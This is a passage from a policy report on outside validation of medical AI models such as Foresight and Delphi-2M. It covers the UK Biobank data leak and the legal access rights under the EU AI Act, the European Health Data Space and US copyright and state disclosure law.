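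That would have been a reasonable compromise, but NHS England is not solely to blame for the delay since then. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), nobody has submitted the project for approval since the pause. The pause was justified because the team had skipped an independent review that other projects had to pass, but the continuing silence about results is harder to justify.

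### Delphi-2M and the Danish test

Public and charitable funders in Britain set up UK Biobank as a charity, so it is a public holder only in a loose sense. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited about 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69, who gave samples, answered questions about their lives and agreed to let researchers follow their health records. Approved researchers from universities and companies around the world can apply to use the data.

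Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M on data from about 400,000 of these volunteers. The model uses a person's past diagnoses and their age at each one to estimate the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. It can also simulate a person's health for up to 20 years. The developers then ran it, with its parameters unchanged, on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark.

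Delphi-2M's average AUROC, the ranking score that Epic also reports, was about 0.76 on UK Biobank volunteers kept out of training and about 0.67 on Danish records. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the model lost roughly a third of its advantage over chance. The change of country may not explain all of the loss, because the score within UK Biobank also fell, to about 0.70, for forecasts ten years ahead. Danish registers also lack the smoking and drinking data that UK Biobank volunteers supplied and the model can use.

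The test was possible partly because both countries record diagnoses with versions of the same international coding system, so the model could process Danish histories. Denmark's registers cover its whole population, and the Danish patients had played no part in the training. Different bodies control the two collections, and neither sells a rival model. The Danish authorities had no stake in the model doing well, and UK Biobank could not have stopped a disappointing result in Denmark. Epic, by contrast, controls access to both Cosmos and Curiosity.

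The developers ran this external validation themselves, with Danish co-authors, so it was not an independent audit. Denmark and Britain are also similarly wealthy and both have tax-funded health care, so the model may lose more accuracy elsewhere. Nature Asia relays the developers' warning that Delphi-2M reflects the biases in its training data and should not be used for medical decisions without further validation. An EU law, the European Health Data Space, is meant to make cross-border research easier.

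### Consent, coverage and access

| | Foresight | Delphi-2M |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nobody asked patients. The data left out people who had opted out of sharing GP records. | UK Biobank volunteers agreed to health research. Danish law allows research on registers without individual consent. |
| Coverage | About 57 million people, nearly everyone in England | About 400,000 volunteers, who were healthier and better off than average |
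| Who may query the model | Only approved researchers inside the environment, and nobody during the pause | Researchers outside UK Biobank, and anyone who uses a version that runs in a web browser |
| Whether the weights may leave | No | Yes, since the developers ran the model on Danish records |

Requiring consent reduces how much of the population a dataset covers. Only about one in twenty people invited to join UK Biobank took part, and poor and sick people were less likely to join. Foresight's data include them because nobody had to volunteer, and a hospital serving a deprived area would want a model trained on such patients.

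The rule on weights determines who can check a model. Staff can confirm that a table of accuracy figures identifies nobody, but they can't check billions of parameters in the same way, and a trained model may reproduce records from its training data. Delphi-2M has about two million parameters, or five for each person in its training data. The smallest Llama 2 has seven billion, which would give Foresight more than 120 per patient. This comparison is crude because much of Llama's capacity holds ordinary language, but it suggests that Foresight has far more room to memorise records.

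HDR UK lists projects that address this problem, including GRAIMatter, which produced guidelines for releasing models from secure environments, and SACRO-ML, which develops software for checking them. medConfidential would keep the models inside the secure environments and release only findings, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That works for medical discoveries but not for a model meant to estimate an individual patient's risk, because the hospital must either receive the model or send the patient's record to it.

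The same difficulty affects testing. According to NHS England's case study, the team's aims include trying Foresight in other nations. If the weights can't leave England, a Danish test would require Denmark to send its patients' records there, which is much less likely than Denmark running a British model on its own computers.

### The UK Biobank leak

In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that sellers were offering its volunteers' health data on a Chinese shopping platform owned by Alibaba. It closed its research platform for about six months, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). On 22 October its chief executive, Rory Collins, said that an independent security company had confirmed that the research platform met security requirements. In mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the national bodies that control health data to approve the reopening.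 It plans to let researchers back in stages, check their identities and their institutions' data management more closely, and look more actively for breaches.

medConfidential says that the platform had a function that let users download the data, which a secure data environment is supposed to prevent. Booth and Smith (2026), in *medConfidential Bulletin, 22nd May 2026*, also draw attention to a test by the Guardian newspaper, which suggested that knowing one health event could be enough to find a volunteer's other entries. The volunteers had agreed to research, but not to this.

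The leak strengthens the case for NHS England's stricter rules. The closure also shows the risk of relying on one holder, since researchers who had done nothing wrong lost access. Any who wanted to recheck Delphi-2M on the population it was trained on could no longer do so, but they could still test it on other records because its weights were already outside the holder's systems. When NHS England paused Foresight, the data, the model and the unpublished results were all in the same environment, so outsiders had nothing to test.

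## Laws that let inspectors and researchers reach closed data

The Delphi-2M team could test its model on Danish records because Danish authorities allowed it. When a data holder refuses access, a researcher needs a legal right to it. Three bodies of law each provide a partial right: the EU's AI Act, the European Health Data Space (an EU law on reusing health records), and a mix of US copyright exemptions and state disclosure rules.

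Suppose a company sells software that estimates a patient's risk of kidney failure from diagnoses and blood tests. It trained the model on a million records from one hospital group. A university with no link to that group wants to check the company's accuracy figures. It needs the model, records of other patients with known outcomes, and enough detail about the training data to confirm that none of its test patients were in it.

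### What the EU AI Act opens, and to whom

The AI Act puts its strictest rules on AI uses it classes as high-risk. Article 6 covers AI in products that already need approval from an outside assessor, which includes most diagnostic software. It also covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or helping judges research the law. The list does not include legal research tools sold to law firms, or software that searches patents or plans chemical syntheses.

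Article 10 requires the developer of a high-risk system to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used, so a company that trained on patients from one wealthy city would have to address the difference before selling to rural hospitals. Developers must record where the data came from and, for personal data, the original reason for collecting them. An auditor would want this record, but Article 10 doesn't require developers to publish it.

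Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as their task requires. They can use an API or another remote connection, so the company need not hand over a copy. Article 74(13) extends this access to the source code, but only if tests based on the data and documents have not settled whether the system complies. Before a diagnostic device goes on sale, the assessor that approves it has a similar right to the data under Annex VII, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the maker's.

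Most of this has no effect yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2028.

| Duty | Article | Position in December 2026 |
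|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training content of a general-purpose model | 53(1)(d) | In force for models released since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Meet data-quality standards for uses listed in Annex III | 10 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Meet data-quality standards for AI in products such as medical devices | 10 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
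| Give authorities access to training, validation and test data | 74(12) | No practical effect until the high-risk rules begin |

Even then, under Article 111, the high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before they began to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. If the company launches its kidney model in July 2028 and does not significantly change the design, it may never have to meet Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

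The summary of training content, which applies to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is the one data duty that already works. Under the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and list the websites that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10%. For material licensed from copyright owners, they state only whether such licences exist and what type of content they cover. A developer that licensed Wiley's journals could truthfully answer "yes" and "text". An auditor looking for leaked test questions would learn which websites to search, but not whether a particular question was in the data.

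The kidney model needs no summary because it does only one job. If the company had built it on a general model, that model's summary would not normally cover the patient records the company added.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 92 it can also evaluate these models and appoint independent experts to help. University researchers could serve as those experts, though the Commission would choose the questions.

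The university has few legal tools of its own. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. If the authority then inspects the kidney model's data, Article 78 requires it to protect the company's trade secrets, so the university may learn that the authority acted but not what it found. A university hospital that buys the model will get a little more information, because Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that state their tested accuracy.

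The 2026 amendments also extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The change helps developers and hospitals that already hold sensitive records more than it helps outsiders who have none.

### The duty to supply health records

The university's best prospect of getting test records is the European Health Data Space. *European Health Data Space*, the European Parliament's official summary, distinguishes primary use of health records, to treat the patient, from secondary use, such as research, policy-making and regulation. Chapter IV of *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) governs secondary use.

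It applies to health data holders, including hospitals, insurers, and companies that develop health products and control patient data. Very small firms are exempt. Article 51 lists the data that holders must make available, including electronic health records. Article 60 obliges a holder to supply the data when a health data access body asks. Each member state must set up at least one of these bodies, which decide on applications. The holder therefore cannot turn a researcher away for fear of a bad result, as a vendor can in Vals AI's comparisons of legal tools.

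An applicant needs a purpose permitted under Article 53. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in AI systems and medical devices. Article 54 forbids using the data to set someone's insurance premium, decide on a job offer or advertise.

The university would proceed like this:

1. It searches a public catalogue, which holders have to help fill by describing their datasets, and picks a hospital group that did not supply the company.
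2. It applies to the access body under Article 67, explaining what it will test and why it needs individual records instead of totals.
3. The body has three months to decide, and can take three more.
4. If it grants a permit, it asks the hospitals for the records. They have three months, which the body can extend by another three.
5. The body normally has two months to put the coded records into a secure processing environment, which works much like NHS England's.
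6. The university publishes its results within 18 months of finishing, as Article 61 requires.

Chapter IV starts to apply on 26 March 2029. A university that applied that day would get its records between late November 2029 and late May 2030 if everyone met these deadlines. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025), genetic data, clinical trial data and research cohorts are added in 2031, and countries outside the EU can apply to join the cross-border network from 2035.

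The university might still be unable to run the test, because the regulation covers records but not the software it needs to test. If hospitals run the kidney model on their own computers, a hospital that has bought it might be able to install a copy in the secure environment, provided the licence allows it. If the company offers the model only as an online service, the university can't send the records to the company, so the company would have to provide a copy voluntarily. PhysioNet's rules create the same difficulty for researchers who want to test commercial models on MIMIC.

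The regulation may help more with provenance. Article 57 requires access bodies to publish the permits they grant, so a company that trains a model on records obtained this way will leave a public trace of which datasets it used. The kidney model will have no such trace because its maker got the records by private contract. But the maker may itself count as a holder, in which case the university could ask the access body for the training records.

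The company would probably object that its selection of patients is a trade secret. Article 52 allows the access body to attach conditions, such as a contract or technical limits, and requires it to refuse access where a serious risk to trade secrets or intellectual property remains. TEHDAS2, a project that helps countries prepare for the new system, has written non-binding guidance on weighing such claims. Holders will have an incentive to claim that nearly everything is a trade secret, so much depends on how the first few access bodies respond. Holders who obstruct access face penalty payments, and an access body can bar them from applying for other holders' data for up to five years.

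Fees are likely to be low compared with prices in the private data trade, where a publisher can ask $10 million for its archive because a customer is willing to pay that. Article 62 lets access bodies recover the cost of handling applications and preparing data. They can also pass on the data holder's costs, but a holder such as a hospital group can charge only for the work of compiling the records. Countries may charge university researchers less.

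### US exemptions and their limits

In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work, even for some purposes that copyright itself allows. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office.

In the 2024 section 1201 rulemaking, petitioners sought an exemption for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy, including studies of biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The Librarian of Congress refused it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports the reasoning of Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office. She found that the difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, and thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. If a company uses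 its terms of service to close the account of a researcher whose questions it dislikes, an exemption for bypassing digital locks would not reopen the account. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office also said that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the reasoning behind the refusal good news, because the Copyright Office stated that common techniques for probing AI systems do not by themselves break section 1201. An American university could therefore put thousands of questions to the kidney model with little risk under that law, but the company could still end the university's access or sue for breach of contract. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office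 must consult, had supported the exemption. In its letter to the Office, NTIA (2024) complained more generally of software vendors "resisting research that could uncover product flaws or vulnerabilities".

Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that an exemption for text and data mining lets university-affiliated researchers bypass the digital locks on films and e-books to build a collection, if they obtained the copies legally and keep them secure. The 2024 rulemaking made it easier for researchers at other universities to use an existing collection.

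The exemption's conditions exclude much of what an auditor of domain AI would want. The university must own its copies or hold a licence with no time limit, which rules out journals that its library rents by the year. The exemption also excludes collections compiled specifically for mining, so a university can't use it to unlock the kind of dataset that publishers now sell to AI companies. It permits breaking digital locks but not breaching contracts, and Authors Alliance's *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (2024) has a section on licence terms that override it. EU law is more generous. Articles 3 and 7 of the 2019 copyright directive let research organisations mine any work they can lawfully access, and contract terms that forbid this are unenforceable.

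Academics will probably keep the US exemption until 2030. After reviewing 43 renewal petitions, the U.S. Copyright Office said on 28 October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. When the Association of American Publishers raised the question of AI, the Office confirmed that the exemption lets researchers break digital locks to compile training data for AI models, according to its reply as quoted in an investor newsletter (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026).

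The Office has also sorted 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The first round of comments closes on 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The six classes that Gayed describes deal with captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, not research on AI systems.

None of these exemptions covers patient records. HIPAA allows a hospital to give researchers records with names removed but some dates left in, under a data use agreement. It also allows fuller access if an ethics board waives patients' consent. The hospital may refuse either request. The American university can test the kidney model on the records of its own hospital, if it has one, and otherwise has to find a hospital that agrees.

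### State disclosure laws

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points and the period of collection. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted or personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

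Copyright owners pushed for this kind of openness. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, copyrighted works are often among the best training material, and developers have often gathered them without consent or payment. The law is less useful to someone testing medical software. It probably doesn't cover the kidney model, which only calculates a risk score and does not generate text or images. Even a generative tool for a hospital's medical staff may not be covered, because the law applies to systems made for the public and does not count those staff as members of the public.

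xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued to stop the law in December 2025. It argued that the disclosures would reveal trade secrets and force the company to speak against its will. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case went on. What companies have to publish is so general that it gives rivals little to copy, but for the same reason it gives auditors little to check.

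Congress has not passed a national rule. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, suggests that the Congress meeting in January 2027 might be the first to address AI copyright comprehensively, and lists the TRAIN Act among the proposals. That bill would let copyright owners subpoena documents to find out whether a developer trained on their work. A publisher could use it against an AI company, but a university that wanted to know whether its test questions had leaked could use it only if it owned the copyright in the questions.

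### Regulators, researchers and competitors

Access depends on who asks and where. A competitor that wanted to examine the kidney model or build a rival to it would share more of the university's rights than one might expect.

| Who asks | EU AI Act | European Health Data Space | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can inspect the company's training, validation and test data, from August 2028 for a diagnostic device | Can apply for records to carry out its public duties, from March 2029 | The Food and Drug Administration sees the evidence a maker submits for approval |
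| University | Can complain to the regulator, or read the summary if the model is general-purpose | Can apply for records to test the model | Can mine e-books it owns, and can ask hospitals for records |
| Competitor | Has the same rights as the university | Can apply for records to develop a health product | Can't use the mining exemption, and can ask hospitals for records |

Article 67 of the health data regulation lets any person or organisation apply, and Article 53 lists product development and algorithm testing under the same heading. A start-up with no hospital partners could apply for the kind of records that Epic's competitors cannot get from Cosmos. But if it trained a model in the secure environment, it would, like Foresight, have to show that the parameters contain no personal data before taking them out.

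American law separates research from rival products more sharply. The mining exemption covers only researchers at non-profit universities, and a court weighing fair use would treat a rival product as the Third Circuit treated Ross's.

### The holders' objections

Holders argue that sharing records exposes patients, and the UK Biobank leak makes this plausible. To prevent such leaks, the European law forbids users to take personal data out of the secure environment. Article 71 also lets patients opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason. Privacy is a stronger objection in the United States, where a hospital that shares records has to arrange its own safeguards and is responsible if they fail.

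A regulator that copies a million records into its own system also creates a security risk, because the records can then be stolen from two places. The AI Act's provision for remote access is a sensible response. Article 78 requires authorities to protect the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it. How well these measures work will depend on the authorities' technical staff, and many of them have never inspected a machine-learning dataset.

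The argument about investment is the hardest to dismiss. Suppose the kidney company paid doctors €5 a record to check the diagnoses in its million records. An access body then orders it to supply 100,000 of them. Through the fee, the company could recover up to the €40,000 it costs to extract the files, but not the €500,000 it paid doctors to check them. If this happened often, companies would spend less on checking their data, and models would get worse.

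Under Article 52, the access body could leave out the doctors' corrections or forbid the applicant to build a rival model with them. The company also loses much less when the applicant only wants to test something, because a university would get an error rate, while a competitor could use the corrected records to train a product that takes the company's customers. The regulation doesn't rank testers above competitors, so the access bodies will have to make that distinction themselves for each permit.
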